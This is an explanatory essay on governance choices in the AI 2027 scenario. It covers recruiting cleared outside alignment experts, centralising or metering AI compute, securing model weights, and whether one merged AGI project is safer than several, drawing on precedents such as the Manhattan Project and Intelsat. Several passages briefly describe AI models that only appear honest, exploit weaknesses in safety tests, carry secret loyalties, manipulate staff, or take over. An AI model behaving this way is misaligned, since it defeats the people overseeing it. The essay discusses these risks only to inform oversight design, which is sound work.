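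Real cases have taken longer, even without a comparable emergency clearance process. Anthropic announced METR's arrival 33 days after Amodei promised to admit embedded evaluators, and METR had already been working with the company. OpenAI named its assessors 65 days after Altman made a matching promise. Individuals can move faster once they have been hired. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) wrote that he was leaving his old job on a Friday at the end of October and expected to start the new one in mid-November.

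### Would more people help?

Newcomers initially slow a project down. The computer scientist Fred Brooks argued in 1975 that adding people to a late software project makes it later, because experienced staff must stop to train them and everyone has more colleagues to coordinate with. Ten people form 45 possible pairs, while 50 form 1,225. If each of OpenBrain's 40 recruits took five hours a week of an experienced researcher's time, the original ten would each lose 20 hours a week, half of a normal working week.

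Dividing the newcomers into small teams with separate questions would ease this problem, and OpenBrain already pursues dozens of research agendas in parallel. But those agendas compete for compute. Suppose alignment progress is proportional to the square root of people multiplied by compute. Five times as many people would then produce only about 2.2 times as much progress, unless the committee also gave them more compute. The gain could be larger for work that needs few experiments, such as reading a model's reasoning or challenging a safety case.

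Scientists might seem unnecessary if AI models do most of the research. In the slowdown ending, the models do all of the coding and most of the thinking. Assuming that models can do this much already looks reasonable for some problems. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes experiments in which Claude searched the literature, proposed methods, trained other models and tested the results, working on one alignment failure at a time. Researchers scored each method by how much of the gap to a perfect safety score it closed, and used a monitoring agent to review methods before they ran. A summary on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* concludes that automating research of this kind "is already practical".

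Those experiments had a score to aim for. It is much harder to judge whether a model smarter than its testers has become honest or has only learned to look honest, and a misaligned model could exploit any weakness in the test. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that OpenBrain's alignment team can produce experiments rapidly but is short of human judgement, because it can't trust Agent-3 to tell real solutions from merely convincing ones. Additional experts would supply more of that judgement.

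Even with outside experts, researchers still couldn't check everything. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents produced. By August 2026, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Agent-4's copies do about 15 million days of human-speed thinking every day, which would leave each of ten alignment researchers with 1.5 million days of thinking to check, or 300,000 each if there were 50 researchers.

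Outside experts would therefore contribute more by choosing good questions than by reading more pages. That is how they catch Agent-4 in the story. Suppose a safety case contains a flaw that any one reviewer has a 5% chance of noticing. Ten independent reviewers would have a 40% chance of finding it, and 50 would have a 92% chance. Reviewers with the same training and assumptions would do worse because they would tend to miss the same flaws.

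This is a reason to recruit widely, including from fields such as computer security. *Total research transparency would be nice*, an essay on opening AI research to outsiders, argues that employees of competing companies have perhaps the most relevant expertise and the best incentives to expose bad practice. They might exaggerate a competitor's faults, but other experts could check their claims. In a merged project, they would be colleagues with a share in its success, so they would have less incentive to expose bad practice.

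The project should also keep some experts out of building a safer model. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), a report on how the US government might run such a project, recommends continuously assessing whether the project is on track to control systems more intelligent than humans. People who had spent three months designing Safer-2 would find it hard to judge that impartially.

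### A reserve of experts

A government could avoid most of the delay by clearing experts before it needed them. Individuals can't apply for a clearance themselves (USFCR, *Security Clearance Levels Explained*, 2026), so a federal agency or an approved contractor would have to sponsor each expert. Transferring an existing clearance can be quick. The Performance Accountability Council reports that transfers within the Defense Department take about two days.

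The reserve would need more than 40 members. If each had an independent 50% chance of being available and free of conflicts of interest, a reserve of 80 would supply 40 on average but fall short almost half the time. A reserve of 100 would fall short about 2% of the time. In practice, a war or a dispute over the project's leadership might make many members unavailable at once. Even 100 people would be more than a fifth of the 450 independent researchers in 2025, so the organisers would have to train new experts as well as list existing ones.

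To be ready, members would need not just a clearance but agreed contracts, leave from their employers, rules on owning shares and regular practice with current frontier models. If 100 members trained for 20 days a year at $1,500 a day, their fees would come to $3 million a year. That is a large sum for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has a $10 million budget, but AI companies could easily afford it. They could contribute to a common fund, provided they didn't choose the members.

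JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists, has studied classified problems for the US government since 1960. Many members do the work during their summer holidays, which shows that scientists can give the government secret technical advice while keeping their university jobs. But they usually take weeks or months to write a report, and the group depends on official sponsors. When the Pentagon ended its contract with JASON in 2019, the government's nuclear weapons agency had to take over as sponsor.

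An AI reserve would be vulnerable in the same way. Officials who disliked its advice could cut its funding, refuse to renew clearances or never call on it. The law could make this harder by letting a scientific body nominate members and any small group of oversight committee members summon them. Embedded evaluators could be the first in the reserve to start, because they would already know the company's systems, but other people would then have to take over their outside reviews of the company.

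## Could most AI computing power be brought under one authority?

By late 2027, one authority could probably control about half of the world's AI compute, but a sale like the one in *AI 2027* would be a slow way to gain that control. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips from cloud companies, which have obligations to other customers and to lenders. A government could rent the same chips, or regulate their use, much sooner.

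### One owner, one operator or one rule

"Centralised compute" can mean that one company or agency owns the chips. That owner would have to buy or seize them, then take over the buildings, loans and electricity contracts that go with them.

Bringing computing power under one authority can also mean that one organisation operates the chips while their present owners keep them as property. The operator would need a lease, administrator access to the machines, and software that works on all of them. OpenAI already operates chips this way. The AI Futures Project says OpenBrain has its original 20% of the world's compute "in collaboration with a large cloud compute provider", so OpenBrain may also have leased some of its chips.

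An authority could instead leave owners and operators as they are and limit how much compute each may use for a given purpose. One such rule is an R&D compute cap, which limits how much compute a developer may use for AI research. It would require a law and reliable measurements, but no mergers.

OpenBrain buys its rivals' compute in the story, but to build safer models it only needs to use the chips.

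### Who owns AI compute and who uses it

The research institute Epoch AI publishes detailed estimates of AI compute, measured in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the peak processing speed of one Nvidia H100 chip. Google's newer TPUv7 chip counts as about 2.3 H100e.

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold computing power equivalent to roughly 20 million Nvidia H100 chips. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle owned over 70% of this computing power. Google alone had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, a quarter of the world total, and almost 4 million of that came from its own TPU chips. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or computers they rented abroad. Ownership is becoming more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that the five American companies' share was 63% in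 early 2024.

These shares are based on the owner's nationality. The American companies also have data centres in other countries, whose governments might object to an American order to hand over the chips.

Most new compute still comes from Nvidia. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* puts shipments in the last quarter of 2025 at 2.96 million H100 equivalents from Nvidia, 976,000 from Google, 226,000 from AMD, 221,000 from Amazon and 132,000 from China's Huawei. Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

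Most of the companies that own the most compute are not the ones using it to build frontier models. The next table gives median estimates from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), with 90% confidence intervals. The shares assume that about 16 million H100e were running at the time, allowing roughly three months for new chips to be installed.

| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (million H100e) | Share of world total | Main source |
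|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | 11% | Rents from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | 10% | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | 7% | Rents from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | 6% | Mostly Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | 4% | Mostly its own data centres |
| Total | 6.13 | 38% | |

### From 20% to 50%

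Suppose OpenAI had been in OpenBrain's position at the end of 2025. To reach half of the running compute, which was 8 million H100e, it would have needed another 6.3 million. Its four rivals in the table had only 4.4 million between them, so taking everything they used would have brought OpenAI to only 38% of the world total.

The other 1.9 million H100e would have had to come from companies that were using them for something else. Google had perhaps 2.4 million running H100e that DeepMind didn't use. More than three-quarters of these would have been needed to fill the gap, but Anthropic was already renting some of them. The answer also depends on how quickly companies install their chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that if installation takes six months, only 12 million H100e were running. The five developers would then have had about half.

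The jump looks more feasible by November 2027, when it happens in the story. OpenAI's compute quadrupled in 2025 while the world's total tripled. If both kept growing at those rates, OpenAI would have about 19% of the total by then, close to the story's 20%. If its four rivals grew as fast as OpenAI, the five would have 66% together, and OpenAI could reach 50% by taking two-thirds of what the others used. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), the supplement behind the story's figures, projected shares for the same five developers that add up to 65%.

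But developers also use their compute to serve customers. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and customers. If its rivals had to keep using half of their compute to serve customers, OpenAI would reach only about 42%.

A single authority might not need 50% of AI computing power. In the story, OpenBrain wants five times as much compute as DeepCent, and China has less compute in reality than in the story. At the end of 2025, the five American developers already used almost six times as much as all Chinese companies owned. Chinese companies can reduce this advantage by renting compute abroad. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100 equivalents sold worldwide were available for commercial rent.

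### Different chips and distant sites

A frontier model is too big for one chip, so developers divide it among thousands of chips that work in sync. This normally requires very fast links, identical chips, and a stable pool of hardware under one operator, according to *Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the internet. A merged project would start with only some of these.

Nvidia's chips run on its CUDA software, while Google's and Amazon's need different code. A project that took over DeepMind's and Anthropic's compute would inherit all three kinds of chip. In the story, DeepCent's mixture of chips also makes training slower and more likely to fail, but a stolen AI model fixes most of the problem within about a month. That is optimistic, but Anthropic already uses Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips, so its engineers would be very useful to a merged project. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales Documentation*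 calls Anthropic by far the largest user of Amazon's Trainium chips.

Rewriting software wouldn't make the chips equally good at every task. Epoch AI warns that one H100-equivalent (H100e) of computing power may be more or less useful on one chip than on another, because their memory and software differ. The forum writer Nesov argues in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* that the largest models run efficiently only on systems with a lot of memory in each closely linked group of chips, and that Nvidia's systems have less of this memory than Google's.

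#### Training one model across several sites

Distance is a bigger problem for training a single model, but money can solve much of it. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a design for a training run that would use a total of 10 gigawatts across 23 sites in the eastern US. Each site would hold a full copy of the model and process part of each batch of data. The sites would then combine their corrections, update their copies and start the next batch.

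A 100-day training run would have about 1.8 million batches, or one every 4.8 seconds. To spend no more than 5% of that time exchanging corrections, the sites would have to finish each exchange in under a quarter of a second. A signal would take only 24 milliseconds to travel through 4,800 km of cable, but the volume of data is harder to handle. Training a model with 72 trillion parameters, at 16 bits each, would produce 1.15 petabits of corrections per batch, so neighbouring sites would need a link of about 6 petabits per second. That is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. Even so, the network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

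A company could plan such a network in advance, but rivals that merged would at first have only the cables already in place. The analyst Dylan Patel, quoted in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, says Microsoft has signed deals worth more than $10 billion with fibre companies to connect its data centres. Those cables don't connect Microsoft's sites to Google's.

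Suppose a merged project wanted to train a model with 10 trillion parameters at two companies' sites. The corrections for each batch would total 160 terabits. If the link between the sites carried 10 terabits per second, each exchange would take 16 seconds, which could lengthen a five-second training step to 21 seconds. With a link like the MAREA undersea cable, the exchange would take 0.8 seconds, which might be acceptable.

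#### Running separate jobs

Most of these problems matter much less if each site does its own work. A thousand small experiments, or a thousand copies of a finished model, don't have to exchange data constantly. Dean expects the leading company in late 2027 to use only 20% of its compute for training runs, with 35% going to experiments, 22% to generating training data and 6% to running AI researchers. A merged project could keep the training runs at its best-connected sites and send the other work elsewhere. It could also give each type of chip the jobs it already has software for.

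Power cuts also disrupt separate jobs less than a shared training run. If one site loses power during a shared run, the others may have to wait for it, whereas a power cut at a site running its own experiments delays only those experiments.

The merged project would leave the chips where they already have electricity, because powering them all in one place would be impractical. At the efficiency of OpenAI's data centres in 2025, 8 million H100e would need almost 9 gigawatts, more than any American power plant can generate. Large new grid connections can take over 55 months to get approved. The project would have to take over the existing power contracts or leave them with the present owners. Utilities already hesitate to sign very large contracts with young AI companies in case they go bankrupt.

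### Customers, lenders and public services

If a real president closed Anthropic, as the president in the story closes OpenBrain's rivals, it would have few chips to sell, because Amazon, Google and others own most of the ones it uses. Rival AI companies also rent data centres from each other. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX up to $15 billion a year for all of its Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2, so SpaceX would lose a very large customer if Anthropic closed.

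However, an owner that had just lost a tenant would presumably welcome another, so the merged project could take over Anthropic's leases. Renting would also require much less money at first than buying. If an H100e cost about $25,000, Dean's figure for 2025, the 6.3 million in the example above would cost almost $160 billion to buy. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025 and had, very roughly, a million H100e on average. At that rental rate, 6.3 million would cost about $50 billion for six months.

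A purchase might also need the consent of lenders and investors. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that outside investors may own part of a data centre through a joint venture or a special purpose vehicle (a company set up to hold one asset). Even a data centre with a single owner may be collateral for debt. A lender whose loan depended on the rent could demand repayment if the government cancelled the lease.

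Some contracts combine all of these interests. Gardizy and Pau of The Information write that OpenAI agreed to pay the chip designer Cerebras more than $20 billion over three years to use its servers. OpenAI would also provide about $1 billion towards data centres and receive rights to buy Cerebras shares. Anyone who wanted to change that arrangement would be negotiating with a supplier that OpenAI may partly own.

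Many people also use services that run on this computing power. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and much of the rest runs search features and recommendations. Meta uses the same kinds of chips to choose posts and advertisements. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI’s Plan To Win* that ChatGPT had about a billion users and that there would not be enough compute to meet demand.

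A government might accept worse recommendations on Instagram for a few months, but it would be more reluctant to interrupt the models that companies use to find and fix software flaws. In a letter on computing policy, OpenAI argues that defending American infrastructure against stronger cyberattacks requires secure compute to run the best defensive models. Officials would need a list of such services before reassigning any chips, and most of the information would have to come from the cloud companies' customers.

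AI developers can't hand over some of the compute that runs their models because other companies control it. For example, Microsoft and Amazon sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through their own clouds. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* says that a developer may be unable to move this compute to research.

### Securing a merged project

A merged project would also have to protect its model weights from spies. RAND's 2024 report on the subject defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the kind of attacker a developer could probably stop.

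| Level | Attackers | Approximate resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One hobbyist, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One expert, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experts, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading states' ordinary operations | 100 experts, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Leading states' top-priority operations | 1,000 experts, several years, $1 billion |

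OpenBrain reaches SL4 to SL5 by December 2027, and a merged project would need about the same level of security because it would be the most valuable target in the world. Today's companies probably fall well short of that. The security standard that Anthropic adopted in May 2025 is meant to stop most criminal groups but not state programmes that specifically target the company, which suggests roughly SL3 at best. Anthropic's security has probably improved since then, but the company delayed its next model in November 2026 partly to protect its weights better. RAND thought that no company could reach SL5 without help from national security agencies.

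Limiting connection speed is one of the simpler defences against theft. In the story, the weights of a model called Agent-3 take up about 10 terabytes, and OpenBrain closes enough high-speed connections that a thief would need over three months to copy the weights. This implies a limit of about 10 megabits per second on data leaving the site, which is slower than many home internet connections.

A training run shared across sites needs very high-bandwidth links between them. At 6 petabits per second, the model's weights would cross in about 13 milliseconds. OpenBrain encrypts its links and monitors them more closely, but it keeps them open, so a thief who gained control of one site might be able to copy the weights from another.

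Separate jobs don't need such fast links, but every site that runs the newest model needs a copy of its weights. If each of 23 sites had an independent 2% chance of a theft over some period, the chance of at least one theft would be 37%. These odds are illustrative, but they are a good reason to keep the newest model at a few strongly protected sites. The others could run small experiments or older models, which would also let the project use some of the scattered American compute (about 20% of the world total) that the AI Futures Project considers too difficult to integrate.

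Sites that still served the public would be harder to protect, because cloud customers run their own software there and many technicians, who would take time to get security clearance, have access to the machines. A project that moved its best model weights into its former rivals' data centres within weeks could easily be less secure than before the merger.

### Reporting and metering compute in place

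An allocation rule would avoid nearly all of these difficulties. Every developer would keep its chips, software and customers, while an authority checked that nobody used more compute for a restricted purpose than the rule allowed. The rule would not give the leading company extra compute, so it suits an industry-wide slowdown better than one meant to protect a single company's lead.

But the authority would need much better information than outsiders have today. Epoch AI infers who owns Nvidia's chips from earnings calls, analysts' estimates and spending figures. It estimates that DeepMind has between 1 million and 2.5 million H100 equivalents of compute. If the limit were 2 million, nobody could tell from that estimate whether DeepMind was complying.

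The US has tried a basic form of compute reporting. The Biden executive order behind the safety-test reports also required companies to report the location and total computing power of any cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, or roughly 100,000 H100s. Trump later revoked the order. The voluntary early-access process of June 2026 doesn't replace that requirement, because access to a model doesn't show officials how much compute its developer has.

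To enforce an allocation rule, an authority would have to collect at least:

1. Sales and deliveries of AI chips, with their type, number and location. A few companies design nearly all of them, so officials could compare the designers' records with those of the data centres.
2. The owner, operator and tenant of each large data centre, including sites abroad. Cloud companies already know how many chip-hours they sell to each customer, but a customer might be renting on someone else's behalf. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the government needs a "know your customer" scheme or something similar, in which cloud companies check who is really renting.
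3. The chips, running time and sites that each large job uses. For example, 100,000 H100s running at 40% of their top speed for 90 days perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, some 15 times as many as GPT-4's training took. A developer could stay below a limit on individual sites by spreading the job, so the authority would have to add the sites together.
4. Electricity use and network traffic, as a check on the other reports. OpenAI's disclosure that it had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 was enough for Epoch AI to estimate its compute. Training also tends to draw steadier power than serving customers does.
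5. How each developer divides its compute between training, experiments, AI researchers and customers.

Very small sites probably wouldn't matter much. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* concludes that people training models over the internet are unlikely to assemble as much compute as frontier developers this decade. A reporting threshold could therefore exempt universities and small companies. Such monitoring would be harder internationally, because inspectors would need access to another country's data centres.

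The split of a developer's compute between research and customers would be the hardest thing to measure. A copy of Claude writing code for a bank and a copy writing code for Anthropic's next model can look the same on a meter, and only the developer's own records would show the difference. Officials or embedded evaluators could check samples of those records, but collecting every developer's research logs would create a tempting target for spies. A limit on each developer's total compute would avoid the need to measure the split, but it would let a company protect its research by giving its customers less.

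## Would a single central project be safer than several competing ones?

A single project would be easier to slow down than several competing ones, but the few people controlling it would be harder to stop. The fullest comparison is *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Forethought considers the overall effect very unclear, but guesses that centralising would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power.

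American officials who have called for a single project have mostly wanted to go faster. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" advanced AI. The next year the energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", according to *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026). The administration is still far from running such a project. Its Super Intelligence Force has no budget or statutory authority, as Stan (2026) reports in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*.

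### The case for one project

Merging the leading companies would remove the pressure to use a risky model before a domestic competitor does. That pressure can weaken companies' own safety rules. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* points out that Anthropic's 2024 policy let the company lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was overtaking it. A single project could set one limit and keep to it.

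A law that restrained every developer would have much the same effect as a merger. Teams inside a merged project might also still compete for compute and promotion. Competition also sometimes helps safety. In 2025, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for dangerous behaviour and published the results.

Fewer projects means fewer chances for one of them to lose control of a model. Suppose three projects each have an independent 10% chance of doing so. The chance that at least one does is 27%, compared with 10% for a single, equally careful project. Scrutiny from rivals would have to cut each project's risk to about 3.5% to make three projects as safe as one. These numbers are illustrative, and they exaggerate the difference if all three projects use similar alignment methods, because the projects would then tend to fail together.

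A merger might also give the US a larger lead, which it could use to work on safety. According to Forethought, pooling compute would speed up American AI at first, then allow a longer pause when models approached superhuman ability. But China could respond by merging its own companies, trying harder to steal American model weights or blockading Taiwan. Bureaucracy could slow the American project, and fewer independent groups would be trying new ideas. A president who had justified the merger as a way to beat China would also find it hard to give up the lead by pausing.

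In *AI 2027*, the merged project is ahead again by February 2028, and its AI, Safer-3, sets out three options: do nothing, race, or make a deal with China. The president chooses to race. In April, some of the alignment team beg for more time but don't get it, because DeepCent is still close behind. The merger gave the project a larger lead, but nobody had committed it to using that lead for safety.

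The security argument is similarly uncertain. One project would have fewer systems to defend and probably more help from the government, but spies would have a stronger reason to attack it and might start sooner. Forethought thinks a merger would be more likely to prevent thefts by less capable groups than thefts by China. The government could also help several separate companies protect themselves.

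Officials could watch one project more closely than five. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission supervises 54 power plants with nearly 3,000 staff, so a regulator with enough experts should be able to supervise a handful of AI developers. If the government ran the only project, it would also be regulating itself.

### Who would control it

The people tempted to seize power in *AI 2027* tell themselves that they are preventing somebody else from doing so. An executive might think that the president will otherwise make the AIs personally loyal to himself, while the president might think that nobody voted for the chief executive. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that nobody acts because some of those who could are not ruthless enough and others fear that their allies or the AIs would betray them. Secret loyalties are also hard to hide while people can read the models' reasoning, but that protection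 soon weakens because Safer-3 is less transparent than the models before it.

The scenario's first political test of the committee's internal checks comes in March 2028, during the presidential election campaign. Safer-3 could be the best campaign adviser in the world, and the committee includes the president and several allies but few supporters of the opposition. The election stays fair because enough members want it to, and the committee gives both main parties equal access to Safer-3, partly from idealism and partly because somebody might expose an unfair decision. When the opposition candidate later says that Congress should control the AI, the vice president replies that Congress would be too slow, and most voters accept this.

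AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* calls this consolidation of power a "less-than-desirable" part of the ending. Members of the team estimate a 2% to 20% chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator, assuming AI itself doesn't take over. They didn't estimate how much a merger would add to that risk.

A merger could make AI takeover less likely and still increase the overall risk. Suppose that several competing projects carry a 20% chance of AI takeover and, if that doesn't happen, a 5% chance that a small group seizes power. The total risk is 24%. A single project that reduced the first risk to 15% would be safer overall only if the second stayed below about 11%. Nobody can estimate either risk well enough to settle the question this way, but the example shows why people who agree that a merger would help with alignment can disagree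 about whether to merge.

Forethought expects a single project to make a coup easier. Fewer outside experts would be able to discover a model's secret loyalties, and the project would have closer ties to the government. Without competitors, it would also have little reason to sell its best models, so everyone else would have weaker AI. The project's designers could let other companies adapt and sell its models, but its leaders could cancel that arrangement later. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) raises the possibility that the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government.

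### Mistakes, critics and foreign rivals

If every team in a merged project built on the same model and alignment method, a hidden flaw in either would affect them all, whereas competing projects would make at least some different mistakes. Centralisation also makes it easier for attackers to choose a target. In the story, China centralises its AI research, which improves DeepCent's security but creates a single point of failure. American cyberattacks, and the precautions against them, slow DeepCent by about 25% at first and later by 40%.

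A government project would probably be secret as well. All outside experts would need security clearances, and evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research would struggle to keep the publication rights they have negotiated. A mistaken safety argument could last much longer if the people most likely to refute it had never seen it. No rival company would be left to find the mistake either.

The merger also has to look harmless to the Chinese government. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that countries can't count AI capabilities as they count planes or missiles, so each may misjudge how far ahead the other is. A government that expects a rival to gain a decisive advantage has a reason to act early. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and an American merger could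 change that. When China considers war in *AI 2027*, its leaders can't easily tell whether the Americans want the merged project's extra compute for safety or for dominance. By February, the American president has decided on dominance.

### A plan for a government project

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, by Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, assumes that the US government already controls AGI development directly, and that AGI could threaten global security if the project is run carelessly. It takes no position on whether centralising is likely or wise. It refers to four priorities but lists only three: find out how hard alignment is, stay willing to give up rapid development, and plan for what happens after AGI. Its seven safety features depend to different degrees on the goodwill of the people in charge.

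| Safety feature | What it would do | What it needs from the top |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Make staff report dangerous capabilities, and let them dissent anonymously | Leaders who act on the reports |
| Pause protocols | Let any technical employee halt a training run at once | A board willing to extend the halt |
| Board oversight | Give technical experts a binding vote on large training runs and internal use | Appointments based on expertise, and respect for the law |
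| Audit and risk monitoring | Have separate teams check the safety work and estimate the risk | Leaders who don't dismiss the auditors |
| Geopolitics division | Track rivals' progress and plan for crises, including a coup inside the project | Leaders who want accurate intelligence |
| Verification project | Develop ways to check an international agreement | Willingness to seek an agreement |
| Automated research plan | Limit how much authority AI has and how much it speeds up research | Willingness to give up speed |

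The board depends least on goodwill, because Congress would create it and give it legal authority. A supermajority of the board would have to approve work at each of several checkpoints, including the start of training and the first internal use of a model. If a supermajority meant two-thirds, the 6 to 4 vote in the race ending of *AI 2027* would not have been enough to keep using Agent-4.

But the president would probably appoint the safety board's members. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as one model, and Trump dismissed one of its commissioners in June 2025. He had dismissed about 17 inspectors general that January. A judge later found those dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone. A safety board could lose its most critical members in the same way when it most needed them.

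The pause protocols are more robust in the first few hours. Any worried employee could stop a training run through a designated colleague, who would have no contact with the model in case it was persuasive enough to manipulate people. The longer the halt, the more senior the people who would need to approve it. This is meant to make stopping the easy choice, but the leaders could still overrule or replace the employee later.

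Hastings-Woodhouse concludes that a project following these rules would probably have to pause because it could not yet write the required safety cases. The plan would therefore slow AI development if the project's leaders obeyed it. It is not meant to solve the wider problem of concentrated power, which is left to others.

### The Manhattan Project and the Atomic Energy Commission

The usual precedents for a central AI project are all government projects meant to develop a technology, not slow one down. The US Army ran the Manhattan Project to build an atomic bomb, initially out of fear that Germany would build one first. The project formally began in August 1942 and successfully tested a bomb in July 1945. It employed about 130,000 people at its peak, most of them through contractors. DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford for its costs plus a one-dollar fee, and the University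 of California managed the laboratory at Los Alamos. An AI project could likewise direct existing companies without absorbing them.

Most workers on the Manhattan Project knew only what their own jobs required. This secrecy kept the project hidden from the public and most of Congress, but Soviet spies such as Klaus Fuchs still passed on details of the bomb's design.

The project also kept going after its original reason had disappeared. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist, left in late 1944 after learning that Germany had given up on building a bomb, but almost nobody followed. In June 1945, a group of scientists in Chicago led by James Franck proposed demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place before using it on Japan. The four physicists on a panel of the Interim Committee, which advised the president, had no votes and did not support Franck's proposal. Seventy scientists then signed Leo Szilard's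 petition urging restraint, but it did not reach President Truman before the bombing. This is why Hastings-Woodhouse wants experts to have votes. The plan also separates intelligence analysts from the people building AGI, because several Manhattan Project scientists later thought that false beliefs about German and Soviet progress had made them less cautious.

The Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, took over the Manhattan Project's work in January 1947. It had to develop both nuclear weapons and peaceful nuclear energy, and later to regulate the private reactors it was promoting. Congress came to see these duties as a conflict of interest and split the agency up in 1974. A government that owned the only frontier AI project and also judged its safety would have the same conflict.

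An expert who advised an AI project to stop could lose access to it, as Robert Oppenheimer lost access to secret work after opposing the hydrogen bomb. In 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission's advisory committee, which he chaired, opposed an urgent programme to build the bomb, but Truman ordered the work to go ahead. In 1954 the commission voted 4 to 1 to revoke Oppenheimer's security clearance, after a hearing in which his opposition to the bomb was one of the charges. The government did not annul that decision until 2022, long after his death.

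Competition can be useful even within a government monopoly. In 1952 the US Atomic Energy Commission opened a second weapons laboratory, at Livermore in California, partly because supporters of the hydrogen bomb thought Los Alamos was too slow. The two laboratories have since reviewed each other's work. A central AI project could similarly have two alignment teams that report separately to its board, but it would have to reward them for finding each other's mistakes rather than for building faster.

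### CERN and Intelsat

Twelve European countries founded CERN in 1954 for research in particle physics that few of them could have afforded alone. Each member state has one vote on its council, although richer countries pay more. CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires it to make its results public. Separate teams run the two general-purpose detectors on its largest accelerator, and both teams found the Higgs boson in 2012. Independent checks of this kind would suit alignment research, but publishing everything would help other developers build dangerous models. Governments are also unlikely to treat AGI as pure science.

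Intelsat's work had more commercial and strategic value. The US and its allies created it in 1964 to build a global satellite communications network, which covered every inhabited continent by 1969. The US had the technology to go ahead alone, but it wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that votes depended on use of the system, which gave the US 60.1% at first, and that the US was guaranteed at least 50.5%. Important decisions also needed 12.5% of the votes from other members, so the US had to get support from some of its European allies. On budgets, contracts and launches, this requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together held 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay such decisions but not block them.

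These terms were temporary, which let the founders start quickly and renegotiate later. The permanent agreement of 1973 capped the American share at 40%. The US had expected to lose its majority and accepted it, but control of a satellite network is worth far less than control of superintelligence. Intelsat's members also wanted it to grow, so its history is weak evidence of how they would have voted on a proposal to stop.

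### Between one project and free competition

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts Intelsat's rules to AI. Nine founding countries would ban frontier training outside a joint project, which would hire existing companies to do the work. The US would have 52% of the votes and could settle ordinary questions alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the support of six of the nine founders. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights, and all their leaders would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres.

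The US would give up sole control, and the other founders would accept a junior role. The project would also speed up AI development at first, with training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than otherwise, to build a lead that would let it slow down later. The proposal's list of major decisions covers models' goals, the release of weights and deployment, but not the pace of training, so the US could apparently speed up training alone. Half the data centres would be in the US, and a president who broke the treaty could seize them and disable the switches. The encryption might keep the existing weights out of reach, but the chips could still train a new model.

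Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a more gradual partnership between the US, its allies and private companies. It would begin with a pilot, grow if that went well and only later absorb other projects. This would give the partners time to learn from mistakes, but Belfield accepts that building such institutions may take years or decades. The plan would therefore be of little use in an emergency like OpenBrain's.

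Governments can also leave the companies separate and require approval for large training runs. In Belfield's version, a company that refused oversight would not be allowed to accumulate enough advanced chips for such a run. The country would give up the extra lead that pooled compute might provide, and officials would have to supervise several developers. But officials could compare one company's safety claims with another's, and a failure at the regulator would not give anyone control of all frontier AI.

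Partial government ownership would change less than a single central project. Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a share of their businesses* that Sam Altman has suggested leading AI companies each give the US a 5% stake. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* that Trump said a partnership between the companies and the public would be "a beautiful thing". Such stakes would share out some of the profits, but the companies would still compete. The government would also earn more if AI companies grew faster, which would give it a financial reason not to slow them down when it might have to.

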